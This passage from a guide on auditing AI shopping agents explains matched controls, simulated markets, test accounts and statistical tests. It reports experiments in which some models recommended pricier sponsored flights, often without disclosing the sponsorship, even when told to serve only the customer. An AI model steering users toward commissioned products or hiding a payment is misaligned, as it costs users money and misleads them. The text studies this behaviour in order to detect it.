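An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In later work, Reuter recommends asking how each group of households would have invested without advice. Households with little financial knowledge are more likely to benefit from advice, possibly even when the adviser has a conflict of interest, but they are also the least likely to detect misconduct. An agent might help novices while costing experienced investors money, so the auditor should report results for the two groups separately.

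### Rival agents and the same agent without the incentive

An auditor can easily send the same request to several agents and compare their choices without knowing which option is best. But an agent can look loyal just because the others are worse. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus seems almost impartial next to Grok 4.1 Fast, even though it recommended the expensive sponsored flight in more than a quarter of trials.

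Rivals may also share a bias, perhaps because they run on the same model or use the same tool server with affiliate links. Some differences have innocent explanations. A shop may block one agent and admit another, or one agent may know from earlier conversations that the user dislikes a brand. A difference between agents is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish steering by itself.

Comparing the agent with itself after removing the incentive comes closest to the counterfactual the auditor wants. The auditor can use matched controls, which are pairs of runs that differ only in the suspected influence. This comparison still misses any bias that both runs share. Suppose the operator has trained its model to prefer partner shops, and the agent pays €212 for the vacuum cleaner with or without the commission. The auditor would find that the commission had no effect, but the user would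 still be €12 worse off.

### What advisers buy for themselves

People who give advice for a living often make the same kind of decision with their own money, and comparing their advice with their own decisions can expose a conflict of interest. An estate agent, for example, has a reason to persuade clients to sell too quickly and too cheaply. If the agent keeps 1.5% of the price, waiting for a buyer who will pay another $10,000 earns the agent only $150 on a client's home, but the whole $10,000 on their own.

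*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared sales of estate agents' own homes in the United States with sales of other homes. After allowing for recorded differences between the properties, the agents' homes sold for 3.7% more ($11,100 on a $300,000 home) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

Agents' homes may have sold for more partly because they were better in ways the records did not capture. That would not so easily explain why they took longer to sell, although agents may also have been under less pressure to move. Still, we would expect the incentive to produce both a higher price and a slower sale.

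For financial advisers, the same kind of comparison gave a very different result. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) used records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who had portfolios of their own. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.43% a year and the clients' funds 2.36%. Advisers put 1.2% of their money into passive funds and clients 1.5%. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks with similar risks.

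The clients received poor advice by those benchmarks, but they lost almost nothing compared with the advisers' own portfolios. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely but wrongly believed in expensive, actively managed funds. Clients lose money whether their advisers are mistaken or self-interested, but the remedy differs, because a ban on commissions would not change the advice of an adviser who already invests the same way.

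To test whether clients had chosen advisers who already shared their tastes, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by their future adviser. Afterwards the overlap rose more than fourfold, so the advisers were influencing what clients bought.

Two findings suggest that advisers didn't hold expensive funds only to reassure their clients. Advisers who left the industry kept buying funds that were just as expensive compared with others of the same type. The average adviser would also have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. An adviser who only wanted to reassure clients would have had no reason to do worse than them.

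Some advisers may exploit their clients even when the average shows no conflict of interest. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves.

### An own account for a model

A model has no home to sell and no retirement savings, so an auditor needs a substitute for the model's own transactions. The operator's own purchases could serve as one. If the operator uses its agent to buy desk lamps for its offices, the auditor could compare those orders with what the agent buys for customers who make the same request.

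If the operator also earns commissions on its own orders, the auditor has to compare prices after commission. With the 15% commission, the €34 lamp from the earlier example costs the operator only €28.90, so it saves €1.10 by choosing that lamp over the €30 one from the shop that pays no commission, while a customer would pay €4 more. Linnainmaa and colleagues made this adjustment for the advisers, who also earned commissions on the funds they bought for themselves.

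If an operator refuses to share its purchasing records, an auditor who can run the model in a simulated shop can still compare how it buys for a customer with how it buys for the operator. The auditor gives the model the same offers in two runs. In one, it buys for a customer under the operator's usual instructions. In the other, it buys for the operator, which earns no commission on its own orders. If the model buys the €30 lamp for the operator but the €34 lamp for the customer, lack of skill does not explain why the customer paid more. If it buys the €34 lamp both times, poor shopping becomes a more plausible explanation.

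Experts' own purchases are another stand-in. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research showing that pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to buy national brands when a cheaper store brand is available. An auditor could compare an agent's choice of painkillers with what pharmacists buy for their own households. Experts' needs may differ from the user's, but the difference should be small for a standard product such as aspirin.

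All the versions that rely on the model's own choices can fail if the model itself favors products that profit the operator. Linnainmaa and colleagues warn that a firm can profit from a conflict of interest by hiring advisers who sincerely prefer expensive products. They doubt that this explains their own results, because the advisers in their sample were independent franchisees whom the firms barely screened. An operator, by contrast, selects its model and can train it. A model trained on conversations that ended in sales of partner products might choose those products no matter whose money it was spending. An own-account test would then make deliberate steering look like an honest mistake. So the operator isn't cleared if the agent buys the same things for it as for customers, but it has a lot to explain if the agent consistently gets it better deals from the same offers.

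## Run controlled purchases in a simulated market

In a simulated shop, the auditor decides which products are on sale, which of them is best for the user and which sellers pay the operator. The auditor can therefore run matched controls, repeating the same purchase with and without a commission.

### Build the shop

The auditor needs a catalogue with a known best product, preferably one that is best whatever the user's tastes. In *CAVEAT*, each request combines firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Exactly one product in each catalogue meets all the requirements and beats the other qualifying products on every preference, so the auditor doesn't have to weigh one preference against another. The catalogue also contains near misses, such as a lighter laptop that is over budget, so an agent that sorts by a single attribute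 buys the wrong product. No names match those on the real platforms, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training about a product's reputation.

The auditor next draws the favoured options at random. Options picked by hand might be almost as good as the best one, which would make the agent's switches look nearly harmless. *CAVEAT* favours six of about 70 products in each standard catalogue, never including the best one. Its results therefore show what happens when the marketplace's interests conflict with the user's, but not how often they conflict. In a real shop, the product that pays the most will sometimes be the best.

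The auditor then runs each request twice, once with the influence on and once with it off. Both runs should use the same model version, stock, prices and wording, and the agent should have no memory of the other run. Even small changes in wording can affect what an agent buys. In one experiment, *CAVEAT* swapped the order of two equally important preferences. In 86 of 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that was best on the first preference, out of those it had inspected. An auditor who reworded requests between runs could mistake the effect of the new wording for the effect of a commission.

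The auditor also has to decide how to turn the incentive off. Suppose the operator's instructions state that a certain shop pays a commission. Deleting that sentence removes the commission, but it also removes the shop's name, and a model might favour a shop just because the instructions mention it. A cleaner control changes the sentence to state that the shop pays no commission.

### Compare the pairs

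Suppose an auditor runs 200 different requests in this way. In each catalogue, the favoured option costs €4 more than an otherwise identical rival. The results might look like this:

| | Influence on: bought the favoured option | Influence on: bought another option |
|---|---|---|
| Influence off: bought the favoured option | 40 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Influence off: bought another option | 30 pairs | 122 pairs |

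The agent switched to the favoured option in 30 pairs and away from it in 8. A language model's output varies from run to run, so some purchases would change even if the auditor altered nothing. The 8 switches away may therefore have had nothing to do with the commission. Some of the 30 switches toward the favoured option would also have happened without it, and the auditor cannot tell which.

But chance alone should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test measures whether the imbalance is too large for chance. It ignores the 162 pairs without a switch and divides the squared difference between the two kinds of switch by their total:

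(30 − 8)² / (30 + 8) = 484 / 38 ≈ 12.7

If the influence made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of audits and 12.7 in about 0.04%, so the auditor can be confident that the influence changed what the agent bought.

An auditor who ignored the pairs would lose much of this evidence. They would compare 70 favoured purchases out of 200 with 48 out of 200, and the standard test for two separate samples would give a statistic of only 5.8 and a p-value of 1.6%. The result is weaker because this test treats differences between the requests as noise, which the paired test avoids by comparing each request with itself.

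The auditor must also report the size of the shift and its cost to users. The share of favoured purchases rose by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 17. The 22 additional favoured purchases cost users €4 each, for a total of €88, or €0.44 per request.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Repeating twenty requests ten times each would still produce 200 pairs, but one oddly worded request could account for ten of the switches. *CAVEAT* allows for this in its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

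### A marketplace that favours some products

*CAVEAT* used matched controls to test how well agents withstand a marketplace's influence. Its nine simulated sites imitate real platforms for lodging, groceries, freelance services and other purchases, and include bot checks. The control version of each site used none of the study's eight mechanisms for steering agents, and the other version used all eight at once. Five models each attempted 52 tasks three times in both versions, for 780 runs per version.

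The agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs with the mechanisms off and in 17.3% with them on. All five models did worse, by 37 to 79 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort had the smallest drop, from 91.0% to 53.8%.

That fall alone would not prove steering, because a cluttered page might also confuse an agent. But confused agents would buy all sorts of wrong products, and these agents mostly bought the six that the site favoured, which accounted for 1.3% of runs with the mechanisms off and 62.8% with them on. An auditor needs to measure both how often agents buy the best product and how often they buy a favoured one. On the general retail site, the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna never bought the best product with the mechanisms on, but it bought a favoured one in only 13.3% of runs, so most of its failures must have had another cause.

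The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the retail site with one mechanism at a time:

| Mechanism switched on | What the site did | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Displayed products neutrally | 60 of 60 |
| Sponsored placement | Put favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 38 of 60 |
| Preferential ranking | Listed favoured products first by default | 45 of 60 |
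| Drip pricing | Showed the price of the required version only on the product page | 50 of 60 |
| Defaults and bundles | Preselected or promoted extras and upgrades | 54 of 60 |
| Promotional framing | Added discount badges and reference prices | 56 of 60 |
| Friction | Added steps to some choices and corrections | 57 of 60 |
| Trust signals | Added badges and made reviews more prominent | 58 of 60 |
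| Scarcity and popularity | Displayed low stock or high demand | 59 of 60 |
| All eight | | 31 of 60 |

*CAVEAT* concludes that every mechanism did some damage on its own, but the data support this only for the first three or four. The agent made no mistakes in the control, so every wrong purchase is a switch from right to wrong. With so few switches, the auditor can calculate the p-value directly by treating each one as a coin toss. Four tosses all land on the same side 12.5% of the time, so the four failures with promotional framing could easily be chance. For the six failures with defaults, the figure is 3.1%, and even that makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 60 runs cover only 20 tasks.

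The mechanisms' effects also overlap. Their separate losses add up to 105 percentage points, but all eight together caused a loss of 48.3 points, not much more than the 36.7 from sponsored placement alone. An auditor with a small budget could learn most of what matters by testing sponsored placement.

Another experiment helps explain why placement has such a strong effect. The researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. In its normal position, agents had looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The agents probably stopped looking once they found something acceptable at the top. Visibility alone cannot explain the increase, since they had already seen the product in most of the normal runs.

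More reasoning helped on the retail site. With all eight mechanisms on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium effort, then levelled off. But when the researchers enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of the control runs and in none of the 50 runs with the mechanisms on, where it always stopped on the first page. These runs cover only five tasks, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact zero.

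These rates don't estimate how often agents fail in real shops. The favoured products were always worse than the best one, and all eight mechanisms usually operated together, but the sites contained no fake reviews or invented discounts, which agents may meet elsewhere. The requests also involved no trade-offs, so an agent that passes such a test could still steer users choosing between a light laptop and a cheap one.

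### An operator that earns a commission

The models in *CAVEAT* had no stake in the sale, but Wu and colleagues tested booking assistants working for a company that earned commissions on some flights.

The models' rate of recommending the expensive sponsored flight depended on how rich the user seemed. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time to users who seemed disadvantaged, compared with 18 overall. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to these users, while Grok 4.1 Fast still did so 80% of the time. Extra reasoning widened the gap, raising the average rate by 17.5 percentage points for privileged users (95% interval 7.1 to 27.9) with no clear effect for disadvantaged ones. In *CAVEAT*, reasoning made agents serve users better. The difference may be because those agents had only the user's wishes to consider, while the booking assistants also had the company's.

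View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the cheapest flight is not always the best. On a long route such as New York to Mumbai, a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline. This is a fair criticism of counting every expensive recommendation as a loss. An auditor can test whether travellers' preferences explain a recommendation by changing which airline is the sponsor. If the model recommends Emirates to wealthy travellers whether or not Emirates is the sponsor, the recommendation is probably based on their assumed tastes.

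Taste cannot explain all of the results, though. In one variation, Wu and colleagues gave users only enough money for the cheaper ticket. The models still recommended the expensive one in 21.4% of cases on average. When users could afford neither ticket, they did so in 31.5% of cases.

In a separate experiment, the user asked for a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. They shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so an impartial assistant should have made the sponsored flight sound better at most half the time. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it made that flight sound better about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The models did not misstate prices or flight times, but when they mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship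 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o judged the wording, so these figures are less certain than a count of bookings would be.

View from the Wing also objects that the models were only following instructions, and that the study therefore gives no evidence that ChatGPT or Claude steers its users. The second point is right, because the researchers supplied the incentive. The experiment shows what a model would do for an operator that encouraged it to favour sponsors, but not whether any operator encourages this.

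But the same encouragement produced very different rates in different models. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. An operator could therefore tell an agent to serve only the customer and still have it favor the sponsored option. Rewording the original instructions in two ways that kept their meaning did not significantly change the rates.

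### Vary the size of the commission

An auditor can also test whether a larger commission has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues varied both the commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted a formula to the recommendations. In their model, a flight is worth V − c/w to the user, where V is the value of the trip, c the ticket price and w the user's wealth. The company earns a fixed profit plus a commission of r × c, where r is the commission rate. The AI gives weight β to the user's interest and weight γ to the company's. If the flights differ only in price and sponsorship, V and the fixed profit cancel out:

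log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / w + γ × r × sponsored price

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the AI recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it does not. The term α captures any tendency to favour the sponsored flight regardless of the prices, the user's wealth and the commission.

Suppose the sponsored flight costs $900, the other flight costs $500, the user has $4,000 and the commission rate is 10%. Take α = 0, β = 10 and γ = 0.01. The log-odds are 10 × (−400/4,000) + 0.01 × 90 = −0.1, which gives a 48% chance of recommending the sponsored flight. Doubling the commission rate raises the chance to 69%. Giving the user $40,000 instead of $4,000 also raises it to 69%, because the extra $400 is then a smaller share of their money. An auditor who changed the commission and the type of user at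 the same time could not tell the two effects apart.

Most of the models responded to the cost to the user, but they responded less consistently to the commission rate. That doesn't necessarily mean they were loyal to users, because a model that always recommends the sponsored flight cannot recommend it more often when the commission rises. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, for example, had a base recommendation rate of 1.00 and a slightly negative coefficient for the commission. An auditor who compared only commissions of 5% and 20% would find no steering in such a model, so the comparison should also include runs with no commission.

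### Randomise the whole page

Matched pairs are a slow way to study many influences. Allouah and colleagues instead randomised several features of a page at once in a simulator called ACES. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose from pages showing eight products. There were eight product types, each with 500 random versions of the page. In every version, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly labelled some of them "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low in stock.

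The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a product's odds of selection. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient for the "Sponsored" label was −0.248, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.248, or about 0.78. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the label lowers the odds from 0.111 to 0.087 and the chance to 8.0%. The chance fell to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label raised a 10% chance to between 19.9% and 42.6%, depending on the model.

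The sponsor label made these models less likely to choose a product, even though sponsored placement worked so well in *CAVEAT*. But a sponsor usually gets a good position along with the label, and ACES measured the two separately. Allouah and colleagues also converted each effect into a price. With GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost 91% more than in the bottom row and still be as likely to be chosen, while a price cut of only 14% would offset the label. An auditor who randomised only the label would conclude that agents resist advertising, and would miss what advertisers gain from the position they buy.

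These price equivalents are close to what an auditor wants to measure, but they are not user losses. The models had no specific requirements to meet beyond picking something suitable for a typical person, so no choice was clearly wrong. Paying extra for a product because it is in the top row probably wastes the user's money, but paying extra for a higher rating may not.

The position effects persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. Asking the models to ignore position made no significant difference with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced the effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

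Sellers can also influence an agent without paying anyone. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite the description of one product in each category, using only the product's real features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model doing the shopping. One mouse pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. If a favoured product sells unusually well in a real shop, its description may be the reason. In a simulated shop, the auditor can rule this out by keeping descriptions the same in both runs.

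### From the tested model to the deployed agent

A commercial agent consists of a model, the operator's instructions and the software that lets it search and buy. *CAVEAT* shows how much the software can matter. It adds a decision procedure in which the model writes down the user's requirements and preferences before browsing and cannot change them later. Before buying, the model can also call a tool that requires evidence that the search was complete and that no missing fact could change the choice.

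With all eight mechanisms on, the procedure raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product on the retail site from 11.7% to 66.7%. In the catalogue of 2,112 products, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share from 0% to 80.0% (12 of 15 runs). When the models got similar advice in a prompt, without the written record or the checking tool, the shares were only 30.0% for Terra and 13.3% for Sol. The checking tool accounted for most of the gain in the large catalogue, where using it alone brought the share to 66.7%. But the procedure needs a capable model, since the smaller Qwen3.5-27B bought the best product in only 4.2% of runs with it. Using the procedure also took 2.6 times as long, so an operator might leave it out to save money.

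Reasoning effort is another setting that an operator may lower to save money. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. An operator that lowered the effort could therefore unintentionally make its agent easier for marketplaces to steer. An outside auditor usually cannot see this setting, so testing the same model at high effort could give a false impression of the service.

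Results also go out of date when the model changes. During the ACES study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The earlier version had slightly favoured the bottom row of the page, and the new one favoured the top. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although the products on sale were the same. An auditor who saw only the sales figures might have suspected that someone had paid for the change.

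Newer models can do much better. With all eight mechanisms on in *CAVEAT*'s retail site, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. The newer models ran at low reasoning effort. The newest of these models dates from July 2026, and those in the ACES and flight experiments are older. The exact rates are a poor guide to what an agent will do after its next update.

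The auditor should therefore record the model version, settings and instructions for every run, and repeat some of the pairs after each update. Ideally, the operator would let its deployed agent shop in the simulated market both with and without commissions. If the operator refuses but the agent can browse the open web, the auditor could put the simulated shop online and send the agent there as an ordinary customer. That would test how the agent responds to a marketplace's tricks, but any commission arrangements in the operator's instructions would apply in both runs of each pair.

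## Collect evidence from live services with test accounts and volunteers

An auditor cannot switch off commissions on a live service, and the operator may refuse to reveal which sellers pay them. But anyone can open an account and ask the agent to buy something. The auditor can then compare each purchase with the offers available at the time, and can use several accounts to test whether the agent treats some customers differently.

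### Duplicate one of the accounts

Suppose an auditor sends the same request at the same moment from two accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user has turned ads off. If the agent buys different things, the reason may be the ads, a product that sold out between the two purchases, or different prices at two of the shop's data centres. A language model may also choose differently even when nothing has changed.

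Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) dealt with this problem in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* by adding a duplicate account, a method they adapted from research on web search. For example, to test whether a site treats Safari users differently from Firefox users, a researcher sends one search from Safari and two from Firefox. Any difference between the two sets of Firefox results must be noise. The browser matters only if Safari's results differ from Firefox's more often than the two sets of Firefox results differ from each other.

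Here is how this could work for a shopping agent. The auditor opens three accounts with the same history. Account A and its duplicate have ads turned off, and account B has them on. The auditor sends 200 requests from all three accounts at once and checks whether the agent bought the same thing as it did for A:

| | Duplicate: same as A | Duplicate: different from A |
|---|---|---|
| B: same as A | 142 requests | 12 requests |
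| B: different from A | 34 requests | 12 requests |

B's purchase differed from A's in 46 requests (23%), and the duplicate's differed from A's in 24 (12%). Subtracting this noise leaves a difference of 11 percentage points, less than half of the 23% that an auditor without the duplicate would have reported.

If ads made no difference, B would be another duplicate, so the auditor can use McNemar's test to compare the 34 requests in which only B differed with the 12 in which only the duplicate did. The test statistic is (34 − 12)² / (34 + 12) ≈ 10.5. Chance alone would produce a larger value in about 0.1% of audits, so this would be strong evidence that something about account B changed the purchases.

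Even this design can mislead, because many companies run experiments on their customers. On the travel site Expedia, Hannak and colleagues found that results for their duplicate accounts never matched, while some accounts with different settings matched perfectly. They then cleared one account's cookies after every search. Its results matched one group of accounts 62% of the time, a second group 21% and a third 9%. Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to groups, and two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the page. The company confirmed that it ran extensive tests on users.

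Suppose the agent's operator does the same, and A and its duplicate land in one group while B lands in another. B's purchases would then keep differing from A's, and more requests would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong explanation. With Expedia's proportions, the three accounts would split this way nearly one time in five. Adding accounts helps more than adding requests, so the auditor should open many accounts, decide at random which of them have ads turned on, and compare the averages for each account.

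### A different price, a different page or a different purchase

Two customers may see different prices for the same item, see different items, or have the agent buy different items for them. These differences have different consequences, though any of them can look like evidence that an agent makes shopping more expensive. A customer who pays more than another for the same item on the same terms has lost money. Seeing different items costs a customer nothing unless it changes the purchase, and a different purchase may be better or worse.

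Hannak and colleagues looked for the first two on ten general retailers and six travel sites. They recruited 300 people in the United States, who ran up to 20 searches on each site in their own browsers. For each search, the researchers' server sent the same search twice without cookies, once for comparison and once as a control.

They found some personalisation on nine of the 16 sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but the differences could be large. One participant saw a hotel room at $633 that cost $565 in both of the server's searches.

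The participants differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell what caused such gaps, so the researchers also created accounts that differed in only one feature. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave logged-in members an average discount of $12 on about 5% of hotels. Travelocity charged users of Apple mobile devices about $15 less for about 5% of hotels. Home Depot showed Android users different prices on about 6% of products, but the average difference was only 41 cents.

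To find out whether a site was promoting expensive products, the researchers scored the order of the products on each page. They added up the prices, dividing each price after the first by the base-2 logarithm of its position, so that products further down counted for less. They then divided the total by the highest total that any order could produce. Suppose a page lists three hotels at $300, $200 and $100. In that order, the total is 300 + 200/1 + 100/1.58 ≈ 563, and the score is 1. If the order is reversed, the total is about 489 and the score is 0.87.

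By this measure, Home Depot showed more expensive products to people on mobile browsers. Priceline reordered its hotels for users who had clicked on or booked cheap rooms, but this did not make the hotels near the top more or less expensive. At Sears, the participants saw cheaper products near the top than the controls did. Hannak and colleagues call a change in the products or their order "price steering", but an auditor who found one would still have to show that it benefited the company at the user's expense. They warn that their method cannot prove that a site does not personalise, because the site may respond to a feature they did not test.

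Volunteers can replace test accounts if they all shop at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a September 2025 investigation of the American grocery platform Instacart, conducted with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. Most of the volunteers joined video calls, where researchers helped them add the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their carts. They sent screenshots of the prices but did not buy anything. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent records complete enough to analyse.

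Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. One Safeway store in Washington, D.C., had five prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

The investigation had no duplicate accounts, but noise is unlikely to explain the price differences, because volunteers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. Location didn't explain the differences either, since 14 people in the same conference room also saw different prices. Nor did age, race, gender or income, which fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random. With only 193 people, though, the researchers could have missed a small effect of these traits.

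Total bills varied by about 7%, which Groundwork Collaborative converts into as much as $1,200 a year for a household of four. The $1,200 is the difference in spending between a household that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. At a Target store in North Canton, Ohio, about 63% of volunteers saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average bill was only about 2% above the cheapest.

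Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). According to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*, the company promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. An auditor could check whether it kept that promise by repeating the video calls.

Price tests like these could also make an honest agent look bad. If a shop shows one user eggs at $4.79 and another the same eggs at $3.99, an agent that buys them for both has done nothing wrong. The auditor has to know what prices were available to each user's account.

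In an article for the online publication ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe an experiment in which each of 265 participants had €15 to spend on an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever was left. The researchers randomly assigned them to ordinary search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used search, by more than €1 on average with the steering version. The products they bought had about the same Amazon ratings as those bought through search.

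Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised prices without improving value, but the chatbots did not make any product more expensive. Participants bought different products, which Zac and Gal attribute partly to Amazon's search favouring best sellers while chatbots favour established brands. Ratings are also a crude measure of value, since customers may expect less of a €6 T-shirt than of a €12 one. To find out whether the extra euro was wasted, Zac and Gal could have asked participants how much cash they would accept instead of the item, as Allu and Kagan did with event tickets.

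The comparison with search also doesn't show that anyone paid for the recommendations. A chatbot may favour famous brands because its training data mention them often. The comparison between ordinary ChatGPT and the steering version is better evidence about incentives, because the two differ mainly in their instructions. Participants who used a chatbot reported less trust and more difficulty than those who used search, but they spent more. An operator's customers may therefore overspend even if they are wary of its agent.

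### What to record for each transaction

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The request, the agent's questions and the user's answers | Small changes in wording can change the purchase |
| The time, the account's settings and the agent's version, if known | Prices and models change |
| The options visible, with their prices, positions and labels | The user's loss depends on what else was available |
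| The full delivered price, including taxes, fees and discounts | A low list price can hide a high total |
| The seller and the exact version of the product | Several sellers may offer the same item on different terms |
| Disclosed payments, including sponsored labels and affiliate codes in links | They help identify the favoured options |
| Any later return, refund or complaint | It can reveal a bad purchase |

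An auditor calculating a user's loss needs the total on the last page before payment, including taxes, shipping and fees. Hannak and colleagues compared prices before taxes and shipping, and the Instacart investigators did not collect taxes or service fees. Their data were still enough to show that customers saw different prices.

The options visible to the agent are the hardest part to record. A screenshot shows what was on the page, but the agent may have read only some of it, or may have received its options from a tool server without opening a page. The auditor can use a separate browser to save the same shops' offers at the same moment. Those offers show whether the user could have got a better deal, but not whether the agent saw it.

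The auditor should also save details that don't seem to affect the bill. In one of the Instacart tests, everyone saw the same bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59. A higher crossed-out price doesn't directly change the bill, but it might make an agent more likely to choose the ketchup.

If the agent asks for approval before paying, the auditor can save money by ending the test at that point. Hannak and colleagues created purchase histories by booking cancellable rooms, at most one per hotel. An agent that pays without asking is more expensive to test because the auditor has to buy the products and return them. The auditor can't use these returns to judge whether users would have kept the products.

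### Where the records can come from

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test purchases | Control over the request and the account | Artificial customers, and a high cost per purchase |
| Browser extensions | The pages that real users see | Can miss what the agent does on the operator's servers |
| Donated receipts | Real purchases, final prices and sometimes returns | Usually omit the request and the rejected options |
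| Operator logs | Potentially every request, option and purchase | The operator controls what the auditor gets |
| Access under Article 40 | A legal route to a platform's internal data | Limited to certain platforms, researchers and topics |

Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, compare several of these methods. Test accounts give the auditor the most control, but they imitate real people imperfectly, especially after the first few interactions. Some services also require a phone number for each account, which adds to the cost. Volunteers provide genuine data, but they differ in so many ways that the auditor can rarely tell which difference matters. It makes sense to use volunteers to find a pattern and test accounts to explain it, as Hannak and colleagues did. (Researchers test human financial advisers in much the same way, by sending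 them trained clients with prepared stories.)

Browser extensions make it easier to collect data from many volunteers. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) reports a three-month test of an extension called $heriff, whose users pointed the researchers to suspicious products and helped extract the prices. Researchers have since used extensions to study how Amazon ranks its own brands. An extension is most useful for auditing an agent that works inside the user's browser. If the agent shops from the operator's servers, the extension may capture only the conversation and the final order.

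Receipts are easy to donate, because most shops email them. A receipt can show that a user paid €34 for a lamp, but the auditor would need another source to learn that the same lamp was on sale for €30. In the EU, users can also request a copy of their personal data, which may include their conversations with the agent.

An operator's logs could supply the missing options, but the auditor should verify them. Harpenau and colleagues recommend checking that data from a platform's official interface match what users see. The auditor could place a few hundred test orders without telling the operator and later look for them in the logs. If some are missing or have different prices, the rest of the logs are suspect too.

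Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services designated by the European Commission that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator must approve the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, and their project must help assess systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. These risks include harm to consumer protection, so a study of biased purchases might qualify. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Data about a large marketplace would probably be easier to obtain this way than data about a small company's agent, which the law's access rules may not cover.

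### Retailers that block outside agents

An auditor could separate an agent's bias from a marketplace's by sending several agents to the same shop, but retailers increasingly decide which agents may shop on their sites. PYMNTS reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. Amazon's ban on outside agents is the biggest obstacle, because American consumers completed 59.7% of their most recent AI-assisted purchases on its website.

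Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken federal and California laws against computer hacking. Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it considered the case.

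On August 4, the appeals court cancelled the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The ruling may therefore not protect an agent whose operator's servers contact shops directly. Amazon also remains free to set rules for its site through its terms of service.

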